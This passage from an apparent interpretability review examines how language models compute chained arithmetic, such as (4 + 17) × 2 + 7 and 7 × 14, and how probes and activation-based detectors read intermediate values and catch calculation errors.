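A weak signal for × and a wrong network state would be the hardest explanations to tell apart, because the format might weaken the signal. Researchers could test this with a product that the model gets right in code but wrong in symbols, by copying only the operator's signal from the code version into the symbolic one. If this restores the correct product, the weak signal is enough to explain the failure. If copying the activity of the late neurons is the only thing that restores it, something else must be wrong with the network's state in that format.

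The causes might also combine. Shared neurons could always raise the sum's logit somewhat, but the network would answer with the sum only when the × is weak. Then lowering α would make little difference at first and then suddenly switch the answer from 98 to 21. The switch should happen at a higher α for products where the sum already has a relatively high logit.

Two problems are too few to establish any of this, so researchers would need to repeat the test on many pairs. In 6 × 12, 8 × 16 and 9 × 18, as in 7 × 14, the sum of the two numbers is also the next term in the sequence they begin. Raising the second number by one gives 6 × 13, 8 × 17 and 9 × 19, where the sum is not the next term.

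## How several operations are chained in one pass

In a problem such as (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, unlike 7 × 14, the result of one operation is an operand of the next. If the model doesn't write out intermediate steps, it has to finish the first calculation early enough for later layers to use the result. Most research on arithmetic inside language models has examined single operations such as a + b and a × b, as Li, Huang and colleagues point out in *Memory or Reasoning?* (2025), so there is less evidence about longer expressions.

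A correct answer doesn't show that the model went through the steps. A person would evaluate the expression above by computing 21, then 42, then 49. A network could instead compute 2 × 4 + 2 × 17 + 7, adding 8, 34 and 7 without ever producing 21. If a model does compute 21, that number should become readable from its activations before 42 does, and replacing it with 63 should change the answer to 63 × 2 + 7 = 133.

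### From 21 to 42 to 49 in Claude

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for such values in Anthropic's Claude models with the Jacobian lens. Unlike the logit lens, it first converts an intermediate vector to the last layer's format, using a matrix that the researchers calculate separately for each layer ℓ,

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t) ]

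Here h_ℓ(t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t, and h_final(t′) is the residual stream at the last layer and position t′, which is either t or a later position. The derivative measures how a small change in the first vector changes the second. E stands for the average over all such pairs of positions in 1,000 samples of text. The lens then applies the model's usual last steps to the converted vector,

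lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

where W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the final normalisation. The result ranks the tokens that the vector would tend to make the model write, now or later, in an average context. A number that the model needs only as a step can therefore rank highly, even if the model never writes it.

Gurnee and colleagues compared three lenses on six kinds of problem with a known intermediate step, including one about the order of operations. The Jacobian lens ranked the intermediate step higher than the logit lens or the tuned lens did on all six. The tuned lens tended to show the final answer instead of the intermediate step.

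They then gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it answered correctly. At the last token, none of the values 21, 42 and 49 ranked highly in the first third of the network. All three then rose together until about 71% of the way through, where 21 reached the top rank. The value 42 reached it about eight percentage points later, and 49 did so only in the final layers. The researchers examined 25 evenly spaced layers, so the gap between 21 and 42 is only two sampled layers.

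Patching gave the same order. To replace 21 with another value, the researchers averaged the residual stream over many prompts in which the first step gave that value, subtracted the average for prompts in which it gave 21, and added the difference at a single layer. This changed the answer when they did it around 71% of the way through the network, but not much earlier or later. Replacing 42 worked at around 79%, and replacing 49 only in the last few layers. If the network has already used 21 to produce 42, replacing 21 in later layers should have no effect, which is what they found.

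Another experiment makes it less likely that a number ranks highly because the model is considering it as a possible answer. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", although the model was about to write the rest of the word. When models had to think about a topic such as citrus fruits as well as do the calculation, the answer to the calculation reached the top five in 72% of trials, down from 95%.

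### Doubling as a single step

For the same expression in Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues built an attribution graph from the lens's directions. Nodes for 21, 42 and 49 appeared in that order, and the node for 42 also received input from a node labelled "doubled". The model seems to have merged the × and the 2 into one operation, doubling, and applied it to 21. Baeumel and colleagues had proposed something similar for addition and subtraction in GPT-NeoX-20B, where the operator and one operand form a function that the model applies to the other operand. The evidence from Claude is more direct because it includes a test of what happens when the function changes.

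In that test, the researchers measured how strongly the activations pointed in the direction of each of two words, then swapped the two values. They did this at every token throughout the upper half of the network.

| Swap | Answer it implies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 21 for 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | 133 became the top answer |
| 42 for 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | 70 became the top answer |
| "doubled" for "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | 70 became the top answer |
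| 7 for another number | 42 plus that number | Implied answer became more likely, but 49 stayed first |
| 4 or 17 for another number | Depends on the number | Almost no effect |

The first two rows are the strongest evidence for real intermediate values, because the same number, 63, led to 133 in one place and 70 in the other. A direction that only pushed the output towards a particular answer would have pushed it towards the same one both times.

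The first addition is harder to follow. The node for 21 received some input from 17 and none from 4, and swapping either number made almost no difference. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that this addition happens outside the directions the lens can name. They caution that most of the influence on the output in these graphs passes through unnamed parts, so the graphs show only a fraction of the calculation.

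A broader experiment gives another reason for caution about the failed swaps. The researchers swapped countries, months, animals and number words in short prompts. For example, swapping France for China in "the capital of France is" should produce Beijing. Swaps between countries gave the expected answer in 42 of 48 cases, but swaps between number words did so in none of 48. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the directions that the lens identifies, or the lens's directions for number tokens may not match how the model represents those numbers. Either way, a failed swap is weak evidence that the model isn't using a number, including the 4 and the 17.

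### Which operation comes first

In 2 + 3 × 3, a model has to multiply before it adds, even though the + comes first. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues, 2025) studied this in Llama 3.2 3B. The expressions had three operands from 1 to 9 and two operators, one + or − and the other × or ÷, with or without brackets. The researchers analysed only the 4,401 of 8,547 expressions that the model answered correctly.

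The logit lens showed the intermediate value as the top-ranked token in at least one layer in 2,799 of these cases (63.6%). The value first appeared between layers 16 and 27, always after an MLP block. Since MLP blocks also seem to produce the results of single operations, a chained calculation may use them more than once. Attention matters for the earlier stages. Removing the attention output in layer 0 caused errors on 95.7% of the expressions, compared with 42.2% for layer 1 and 24.2% for layer 7. Removing it after layer 19 had little effect.

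The 63.6% could be too low as a measure of how often the model computes the intermediate value, because the model may represent some values in a form the lens can't read. It could also be too high, because with operands this small, the intermediate value is often already in the prompt. In 5 + 3 × 1, for instance, the product is 3, and a 3 at the answer position could just be a copy of the operand.

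Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues also trained a linear probe, which could predict the intermediate value well from the activations of almost every layer after the first. This is only limited evidence that the network computed the value, because a linear probe can add. If the activations contain 3 and 4, the probe can produce 7 even when the network has not. It can also approximate a product. When two digits each range evenly from 1 to 9, a weighted sum of the two accounts for about 88% of the variation in their product. The logit lens results are therefore better evidence that the network has done the calculation, because they show the value itself in the later layers.

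The researchers tested whether the model encodes which operator to apply first by training a classifier on the vectors at the operator tokens in layer 0, before and after the attention step. They report 100% accuracy on the test problems and conclude that the attention step adds information about precedence.

However, "2 × 3 + 4" and "2 × (3 + 4)" are identical up to the ×, and the vector at a position cannot depend on later tokens. If the × is its own token, it therefore has the same vector in both expressions, even though the multiplication is done first in one and second in the other. A perfect score is possible only if the test contained no such pairs, or if the tokeniser joined the × to the bracket after it, in which case the classifier could have just detected the bracket. For expressions like these, the model must determine the order at a later token.

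That conclusion fits the findings of Wen, Zheng and colleagues, who report that models solve two-operator problems through interactions between the operators and between the operands. In 2 + 3 × 3, for example, a model cannot apply the + correctly until it has combined the + with information about the ×.

Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues also tried to make the model calculate in the wrong order. For 3 + 4 × 5, the correct answer is 23, but working from left to right gives 35. They swapped single entries between the vectors at the + and the ×, found which swaps raised the logit of 35 the most, and then made those swaps together. In several cases, this made the left-to-right answer the top prediction. If the model had simply mixed up the two signs, one would expect it to calculate 3 × 4 + 5 and answer 17 instead of 35.

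But the researchers selected those entries for raising the logit of 35, and they give examples instead of a success rate. Such a search might find entries that raise that logit for reasons unrelated to the order of operations. A stronger test would be to find the entries with one expression and then use them on other expressions.

When every operator is a +, a model could add any two of the numbers first without changing the answer. Polyakov and colleagues isolated representations of partial sums in problems with three operands and measured how these influence the final logits. Coincidences are a problem here too. In 1 + 3 + 4, one of their solved examples, the first partial sum is 4, which is also the last operand. A problem such as 2 + 3 + 9 would be clearer, because its possible partial sums (5, 11 and 12) all differ from the operands and from the total, 14. The partial sum that appeared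 would also indicate which two numbers the model had added first.

### Where three operands fail

GPT-NeoX-20B usually adds two numbers correctly but almost always fails on problems with three. Baeumel and colleagues suspected that too little of the input reaches the answer position. They expected the model to succeed only if the logit lens showed at least two of the three operands and both operators there. In 62% of the samples, at most one operand became the top-ranked token at that position after any attention layer.

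Missing operands can't explain all the failures. At least two operands were visible in the other 38% of the samples, but no more than 12% of all the answers were correct, so at least 26% of the samples met the researchers' condition for operands and still failed. The condition is also uncertain, because the same model usually solved two-operand sums even when only one operand was visible. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same kind of problem would be more informative, but there were few right answers to compare.

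GPT-NeoX-20B may also fail because it has too few layers. Its answers to larger two-operand sums emerged only around layers 35 to 40 of 44, which would leave very few layers for a second operation that had to wait for the first. In Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, 21 was ready 71% of the way through the network, and the next step took only another eight percentage points. A second operation may need much less depth than the first, because the network can collect its remaining inputs while the first is still running. No one appears to have tested whether a lack of layers causes GPT-NeoX-20B's failures.

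### More positions without more layers

If depth is the constraint, extra tokens should not let the network carry out a longer sequence of steps, though they might help in other ways. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested this on two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, by placing meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer.

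The network processes all the tokens of a prompt in one pass, so filler tokens give it more positions at which to store and combine vectors but do not add layers. The models answered three kinds of arithmetic question without writing out their working. The first required them to recall a number and add another to it, as in "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" The second required them to recall two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6). The third was a chain of equations in which every value came from the prompt.

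| Task | Model | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recalled number plus a given number | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Two recalled numbers | DeepSeek V3 | 21.1% | 24.1% |
| Two recalled numbers | Kimi K2 | 27.3% | 35.6% |
| Chain of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31.1% | 61.0% |
| Chain of equations | Kimi K2 | 18.4% | 36.4% |

Filler made of dots, consecutive numbers or the letters of the alphabet helped by similar amounts, whereas scrambled numbers or letters helped less. Filler placed before the question did not help, which makes sense because positions before the question can't contain any information about it.

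Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to read the filler positions. On questions with two recalled numbers and ten dots, DeepSeek V3 represented the first number mostly at the early dots and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both recalled numbers were still readable but the correct sum was nearly absent. The researchers conclude that the model had retrieved both facts but failed to combine them. A Jacobian lens made for DeepSeek V3 found all three values at the same layers and positions as the logit lens.

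This result is partly unavoidable, because the top-ranked number in the last layer at the answer position is the one the model is about to write. When the answer is wrong, the correct sum therefore cannot rank first there. The presence of both operands is more informative, because it rules out a failure of memory as the usual cause of wrong answers.

The analysis also searched only for the correct sum, so it can't distinguish a model that didn't add from one that added incorrectly or used another operation. If a model added instead of multiplying and answered 21 to 7 × 14, the same kind of search would find both operands but not the correct result. To identify an operation error, researchers would also have to search for the results of other operations.

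Patching showed that the model uses what it stores at the filler positions. Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied what the model had stored at 100 filler dots from one run into the other. The first question's answer typically rose from rank 96 to rank 11 in the second run, and the model gave it as its answer 13% of the time. With chains of equations, it rose from rank 236 to rank 15, but the model gave it only 6.4% of the time. The model can still use the question directly at the answer position, which may explain why the first question's answer rarely replaced the second's.

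The chains also show how the extra positions help. Suppose a problem sets ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and asks for 3da − 79. The model needs the values 51, 102, 81, 243 and 164, in that order. Without filler, DeepSeek V3 formed such values at the answer position, with the earlier steps in earlier layers and the answer in later ones. With 25 filler dots, the values followed the same order through the layers but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning instead, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

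So filler seems to give a single pass more room to compute, even though the model writes out no intermediate steps. Keeping the values at separate positions might reduce interference between them, but the study doesn't establish why the extra room helps.

A model can also write the filler itself. Kimi K2.5, a later model trained for reasoning, followed an instruction to write filler instead of words in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on chains of equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with dots and to 45.8% with counting. Writing filler takes many runs of the network, but the filler contains no results that later runs could use.

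The intermediate values in the filler are fairly easy to recover. Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens at every filler position, subtracted the average over many questions to remove tokens that always appear, and gave the 50 highest-scoring tokens to another language model to interpret. It identified these values in 82% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and task.

### Why long multiplication takes several steps

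A long product is a chain of operations even though the prompt contains only one × sign. Unless the network has memorised that 7 × 14 is 98, it has to compute something like 7 × 4 = 28 and 7 × 10 = 70, then add them. The number of steps grows quickly with the number of digits. Multiplying two four-digit numbers involves 16 pairs of digits, while adding them involves only four.

The steps also depend on one another. Counting from the right, the fourth digit of the product depends on the four digit products in its own column and, through the carry, on six more in the three columns to its right. That makes ten products, compared with at most four pairs of digits for the fourth digit of a sum. Writing the digits from right to left doesn't remove this dependence. If a column adds up to 28, the model writes an 8, but the carry of 2 doesn't appear in the text, so a later run has to recompute it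 or retrieve it from stored activations.

Bai and colleagues compared two ways of training small transformers to multiply four-digit numbers. Networks trained only on problems and answers learned a method that missed the links between distant digits, and they failed at the task. Another network was trained with written working that the researchers gradually removed. It learned the task and stored information about the products of digit pairs at earlier token positions, which served much the same purpose as the dots in DeepSeek V3.

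Bai and colleagues also found that a network could learn the task without written working if an extra training signal made it predict the running total for each column, including the carry. The architecture can therefore hold the necessary intermediate values, but training only on final answers may not teach a network to compute them. These networks were tiny and performed only this task, so the result may not explain why a large language model gets a particular product wrong. But it suggests that ordinary training could leave a model with a shortcut that works for only some products.

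### When values form during written reasoning

A model that writes out its working could still have calculated the answer beforehand. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (CoT is chain of thought, or written reasoning), using problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Each prompt included three examples solved step by step, and the models answered almost all the problems correctly.

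The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each layer, token position and variable on 10,000 problems, then tested each probe on 2,000 others that shared no calculations with the training problems. All values were single digits. The results below are from the best probes for Qwen2.5-7B on three-step problems, such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2.

| Variable | Calculations needed | Accuracy before the written working | Accuracy during it |
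|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 50.6% | 100% |
| B | 2 | 22.6% | 100% |
| A | 3 | 18.1% | 100% |

The model seems to have made some progress on the first calculation while reading the problem, but little on the calculations that depended on it. Probes could read a value that the problem stated directly, such as B = 2, with 100% accuracy before the model began its written working. During the working, probe accuracy for a variable rose a few tokens before its value appeared in the text. Eight other models, from the Qwen, Yi, Llama and Mistral families, showed the same pattern on two-step problems.

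The models did not calculate everything they could. Some problems included an equation irrelevant to the question, and no probe of Qwen2.5-7B recovered that equation's result with more than 44% accuracy at any point.

Kudo and colleagues then used patching to find out which parts of the text the answer depended on, copying in activations from a run on a different problem, one equation and four layers at a time. In Qwen2.5-7B, patching the written working often changed the final answer, but patching the original problem rarely did. Intermediate steps showed the same pattern. When the model was about to write the 5 in "B = 5", patching the line it had just written, "B = 2 + 3", changed the result, while patching the same equation in the problem had almost no effect. The model relied on the most recent place where the information appeared. Some models from other families depended slightly more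 on the original problem.

The researchers conclude that the written working faithfully shows how these models reach their answers. That is reasonable for this task, but the models may still have been able to calculate the values without writing them. The examples in the prompt had them write out every step, so calculating ahead was unnecessary. DeepSeek V3 formed the intermediate values of similar chains in a single pass when it had to answer at once. Kudo and colleagues also acknowledge that models may behave differently on problems simple enough to solve without written steps, and 7 × 14 may well be one.

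An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues supports the idea that writing out steps replaces some of the network's internal computation. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while removing the ten strongest Jacobian lens directions at each token position, except those for words the model was about to write. The removal reduced accuracy much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly.

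## What the network holds when the answer is wrong

If a model answers 7 × 14 with 21, the correct product, 98, may be missing from its activations, or it may be present but affect the output too little. Earlier results suggest that the right answer tends to be missing. Brauer and colleagues found almost no trace of the correct sum when DeepSeek V3 answered wrongly, and Štefánik and colleagues could read the correct result from Llama 3.2 3B much less often when it answered wrongly. But results from probes trained on a smaller model's mistakes suggest otherwise.

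### Two answers in one vector

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, studied Gemma 2 2B on sums of two three-digit numbers with totals below 1,000. Gemma writes one digit per token, so at the equals sign it only has to produce the hundreds digit. It got 3,329 of 319,972 sums wrong, about 1%. All but one of the wrong answers had the wrong hundreds digit, and about two thirds also had a wrong tens digit.

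The researchers collected 800 of these sums, balanced between right and wrong answers, and used 70% for training and the rest for testing. At each of the 26 layers, they trained probes on the residual stream at the equals sign. Some probes had to predict the digit the model was about to write, and others the digit it should have written. The circular probe learns two directions, w₁ and w₂, and turns an activation x into a digit with

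ŷ = (10/2π) · atan2(w₁·x, w₂·x)

where atan2 gives the angle of the point with those two coordinates. The other types were a straight-line fit, a logistic regression with one direction per digit, and a small neural network.

The straight-line fit failed in every layer. The other three reached about 92% accuracy for the digit the model gave in the last few layers, and more than 90% for the correct digit.

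The model's digit and the correct digit are the same whenever the model is right, so the probe's success at finding the correct digit is only informative when the model is wrong. If half the test answers were wrong, an overall accuracy of 90% means the probe found the correct digit in at least 80% of those wrong answers. This may be fairly easy if a wrong digit is usually one away from the correct one, as in a carry error, because a probe that can read the model's digit then only has to identify which neighbouring digit is correct. Sun and colleagues do not report how far off the wrong digits were.

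Results from Wen and colleagues suggest how one vector could reveal both the digit the model writes and the correct one. In the final layer of Qwen3-4B, activations form a cluster for each digit the model writes. Each cluster is split by the correct carry, so a 3 that includes a carry of 1 lies apart from a 3 that doesn't. Wrong answers lie between clusters, so a 3 that should have been a 4 is on the side facing the 4s. In that case the activation only narrowly favors 3 over 4, which doesn't justify claiming that the network knows the answer is 4.

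This may also explain why Brauer and colleagues found so little. They looked for the whole correct sum among the logit lens's top-ranked tokens, while a trained probe can detect a weak signal for a single digit.

### Whether the probe does the addition

The probe may be adding the operands itself, which is also the main objection to the probes for intermediate values in expressions such as 2 + 3 × 3.

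Sun and colleagues tested whether their neural-network probes were doing the addition themselves. At layer 5, the probes could read each digit of the operands with 88% to 100% accuracy, so if they were adding, they should also have found the correct hundreds digit of the sum there. They could do so reliably only in much later layers. The researchers conclude that the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the result that the network has already computed.

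The control is less convincing for the later layers, where the network may already have turned the operands into column totals and an estimate of the carry, leaving the probe with a much easier final step. The correction method that Wen and colleagues tested uses separate probes for those two quantities. The circular probe's success helps answer the objection, because a probe with two directions has little room to learn addition.

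A causal test would show whether the model uses the information that the probe reads. Researchers could change only that part of the activation, so that the probe reads 4 instead of 3, and check whether the model then writes 4, but Sun and colleagues did not try this.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar test on carries, which probes could also read. The researchers swapped the carry between problems using a version of distributed alignment search, the method Feucht and colleagues applied to months. They chose problems in which changing a carry from 0 to 1, or from 1 to 0, should alter just one digit of the answer. Over 64 pairs of problems, the swap produced the predicted answer once in a model labelled SFT (supervised fine-tuning) and eight times in one labelled Full. Another kind of patch, tried on a different set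 of 64 pairs, never produced the predicted answer.

These failures don't prove that the models ignore the carry. As the paper acknowledges, the researchers may have intervened in the wrong place or trained the swap poorly, or the models may not represent the carry as a separate quantity.

### Detecting errors before the model writes them

Sun and colleagues next built error detectors. Some compared the predictions of two probes, one for the model's digit and one for the correct digit, and reported an error if they disagreed. Another was a single classifier trained to label answers as right or wrong. All were close to chance in early layers, but most exceeded 90% accuracy in later ones, and some approached 95%. The results were similar when they mixed subtractions with additions, used operands of up to five digits, or switched to Microsoft's Phi-3.

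These accuracies come from test sets with about as many wrong answers as right ones. In normal use, Gemma gets about 99% of such sums right. A detector that was 95% accurate on both right and wrong answers would therefore raise about five false alarms for every error it caught.

The detectors may also respond partly to how hard a problem is. The researchers sampled the right answers at random, so many probably came from easy sums. A stricter test would compare wrong answers with right answers to equally hard sums, such as those whose tens digits add up to 9.

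To test the detectors on written reasoning, Sun and colleagues took GSM8K word problems that require only addition and replaced the numbers with new three-digit ones. Gemma wrote each step as an equation, and the researchers applied the detectors at the equals sign. On 685 steps, the detectors were near chance until about layer 15 and reached 80% to 90% in the final layers. Detectors trained only on plain sums did almost as well, at about 85%. When the model could write its steps in ordinary language, the best detector reached 72%.

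### Asking the model to try again

A detector could help a model correct itself by flagging the steps to redo. Sun and colleagues used a detector trained on plain sums. It flagged 200 of the 685 steps, and 178 of those were wrong. After each flagged step, they inserted a message, such as "That step looks suspicious", and repeated the equation up to the equals sign.

| Type of message | Wrong steps corrected, out of 178 | Right steps left unchanged, out of 22 |
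|---|---|---|
| Says the step looks suspicious | 21 | 22 |
| Says the step looks incorrect | 21 | 22 |
| Says the calculation is incorrect | 18 | 22 |
| Says the step is definitely wrong | 16 | 21 |
| Admits an error and promises to go step by step | 11 | 22 |

Even with the best warning messages, the model corrected only 11.8% of the errors. It had to redo the sum in the same way, with the same weights, so it is unsurprising that it usually failed again. The experiment didn't test the model repeating the step without a warning, so it is unclear how much the warning helped.

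### Why models accept wrong answers

A model might also notice an error by rereading what it has written. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, studied how four small models check solutions to simple word problems that add two single-digit numbers. Each prompt contained a worked solution, and the model had to judge whether it was valid. Some solutions had a wrong result, such as "5 + 8 = 16", followed by the correct final answer, 13. Others gave 16 as the final answer too.

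The table shows how often each model rejected the faulty solution and also accepted its correct counterpart.

| Model | Wrong number in the equation only | Same wrong number in both places |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 89.5% | 41.0% |

All four models could complete the equations correctly every time, so they did not fail because the sums were too hard. To find out what went wrong, Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the connections between components that affected the verdict. They estimated the effect of patching each connection as

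effect ≈ |(z_faulty − z_correct) · ∂P/∂z|

where z is the activation passing along the connection, taken from the faulty or the correct solution, and P measures the difference between the logits for the two verdicts. This is much faster than patching every connection but less exact. Fewer than 0.1% of the connections were enough to reproduce a model's verdicts.

Many of these connections involve "consistency heads", attention heads in the lower and middle layers that compare the number in the equation with the one in the final answer. One such head, in layer 12 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, attends strongly to digits that match. The model can detect an error when the solution gives 16 in one place and 13 in the other, because the second digits differ, but it usually accepts 16 in both places.

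To test this, the researchers gave Qwen solutions with 16 in both places and replaced the attention patterns of six consistency heads with amplified patterns from a solution with mismatched numbers. The model then became much better at rejecting the repeated errors.

The components that calculate 5 + 8 are mostly in higher layers, and a probe could reliably read the correct sum only there. A comparison in layer 12 cannot use a result that first appears in layer 22, so the model can calculate 13, but too late to compare it with the 16 in the text.

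Bertolazzi and colleagues therefore took Qwen's residual stream in layer 22 at the first digit of the written result and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. Qwen reads one digit at a time, so by layer 22 the vector at the 1 of 16 presumably contains the digit that should come next, 3. The intervention makes this available to the early layers as they process the 6. Accuracy on repeated errors rose by around 81% (apparently percentage points), with little loss on solutions with an error only in the equation. Similar interventions helped Qwen2.5-Math and Phi-3 considerably, but helped Llama 3.2 less.

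This gives causal evidence that the late layers contain information useful for checking, which the model can use if it arrives early enough. But the researchers planted these errors in sums the models could already do. The results may not apply to a calculation the model gets wrong itself, or to larger models. If a model that checks this way wrote "7 × 14 = 21, so there are 21 pens", it would probably accept the answer, because the two 21s match.

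### Signals of error and uncertainty

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a linear probe on Qwen2.5-3B's activations at the end of longer written solutions to mathematics problems. The probe predicted which solutions were wrong with an AUROC of 0.95, on the same scale that Arora and colleagues used for single neurons (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

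The probe was much less useful for choosing between solutions to the same problem. Using it to choose among 12 attempts gave a correct solution 62% of the time, compared with 56% for choosing at random and 75% for taking the most common answer. Much of the 0.95 therefore probably comes from distinguishing hard problems from easy ones. Wrong solutions still scored somewhat higher than right solutions to the same problem.

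Yuan and colleagues also failed to repair the errors. Subtracting the probe's error direction during generation raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. Blending Qwen2.5-3B's activations equally with those from a correct solution reduced its accuracy from 65% to zero. They conclude that the signal indicates errors without causing them. The blending result is weak evidence for this, because activations taken from one text may disrupt the generation of another regardless of what they contain.

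Some of what detectors find inside a network may also be visible in its output. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that adding internal activations to output-based signals raised AUROC by 0.004 or less on one task and by 0.03 to 0.06 on multiple-choice questions. Sun and colleagues did not compare their detectors with the probabilities Gemma gave to each digit, which might already show that 3 and 4 were similarly likely.

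Being uncertain is also different from being wrong. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions to separate features that accompany uncertainty from those that accompany wrong answers. A model that mistakes × for + could give 21 with high confidence, so a detector based on uncertainty would miss the error.

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model had to select the right value from about 50 candidates. When it chose the wrong one, a probe on the last layer still identified the right one 73.9% of the time. That task did not involve arithmetic, and selecting a value is different from calculating it.

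### Multiplying 7 by 14 too early

One published example does involve both 7 × 14 = 98 and 14 + 7 = 21, though not as a matched pair of prompts. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, describe how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct evaluated

(7 × ((5 + 9) + 7))

The model correctly wrote that 5 + 9 is 14. It should then have added 7 to get 21, but it multiplied 14 by 7 to get 98. It then added 7 and answered 105 instead of 147.

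Zhao and colleagues had trained a classifier to detect errors from attribution graphs, the kind of diagram Lindsey and colleagues used to study addition in Claude. They made a graph for each written step and trained the classifier on properties such as the number of active features and how strongly they influenced the output. The classifier flagged the multiplication as wrong, and the researchers traced the error to an unusually active feature in the last layer associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero and reran the step, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and went on to the correct answer.

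The model multiplied correctly but at the wrong point in the expression, unlike an operation error, which would give 21 for 7 × 14. Its steps began with words such as "Multiply" or "Add", so zeroing a multiplication feature in the last layer may simply have made it less likely to write "Multiply". The result shows that the feature influenced the choice of step in this example, but not that it controls which calculation the network performs between × and the answer. The researchers corrected another error by strengthening a feature, but they do not report a success rate for such repairs.

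Across many arithmetic expressions, the graph detector had an AUROC of 0.92. Simple probes scored only about 0.54, much worse than expected from the detectors in the study by Sun and colleagues. But these probes used activations averaged over a whole written step instead of those at the equals sign, and they had to recognise badly chosen steps as well as miscalculations.

The graph detector did not transfer well between tasks. Trained on arithmetic expressions, it scored 0.57 on GSM8K, and trained on GSM8K, it scored 0.55 on arithmetic. Training on all the tasks together brought the arithmetic score back to 0.91. The detectors that Sun and colleagues built transferred much better, but they were trained on additions and tested on additions with similar numbers.

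### Would a carry detector catch 21?

No published test appears to have examined whether an error detector can recognise a sum given in place of a product. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) comes close by comparing prompts with versions in which the sign is flipped. The researchers ran the flipped version but copied in the original activations of components involved in the calculation. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, this tended to restore the original answer more strongly for problems that the model normally got right. The signal for the correct operation may therefore be weaker in problems that the model gets wrong. But the researchers counted answers only as right or wrong, so their analysis doesn't show whether the wrong ones came from the other operation.

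A detector trained on carry errors in addition would probably miss the error if a model asked for 7 × 14 added the numbers and answered 21. A probe trained to find the correct result of additions would read the 2 of 21, and a probe for the model's output would read the same 2, so the detector would find no mismatch to flag.

The consistency check that Wen and colleagues used would fail for the same reason. In 7 + 14, the tens digits add up to 1 and the carry adds another 1, so the check requires a 2, which the model writes. A classifier trained to detect uncertainty between neighbouring digits should not flag the error either, unless competition between the sum and the product produces similar activations.

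If a model gets 7 × 14 wrong, a detector trained on products could catch the error as long as the network still contains 98. But if information about the × never reached the equals sign, the network might not contain 98. A powerful detector could still catch the error by multiplying 7 by 14 itself, although this wouldn't show that the network had the right answer.

Researchers could also check the operation instead of the result. One probe would read the operator in the prompt, and another would use late activations to determine whether the network had added or multiplied. Both could be trained on correct sums and products, so researchers would not need many examples of operation errors. But the second probe might learn to detect the × sign instead of the calculation. To rule this out, researchers could patch the operator's signal so that the model answers "7 × 14 =" with 21, and check whether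 the probe then classifies the operation as addition.
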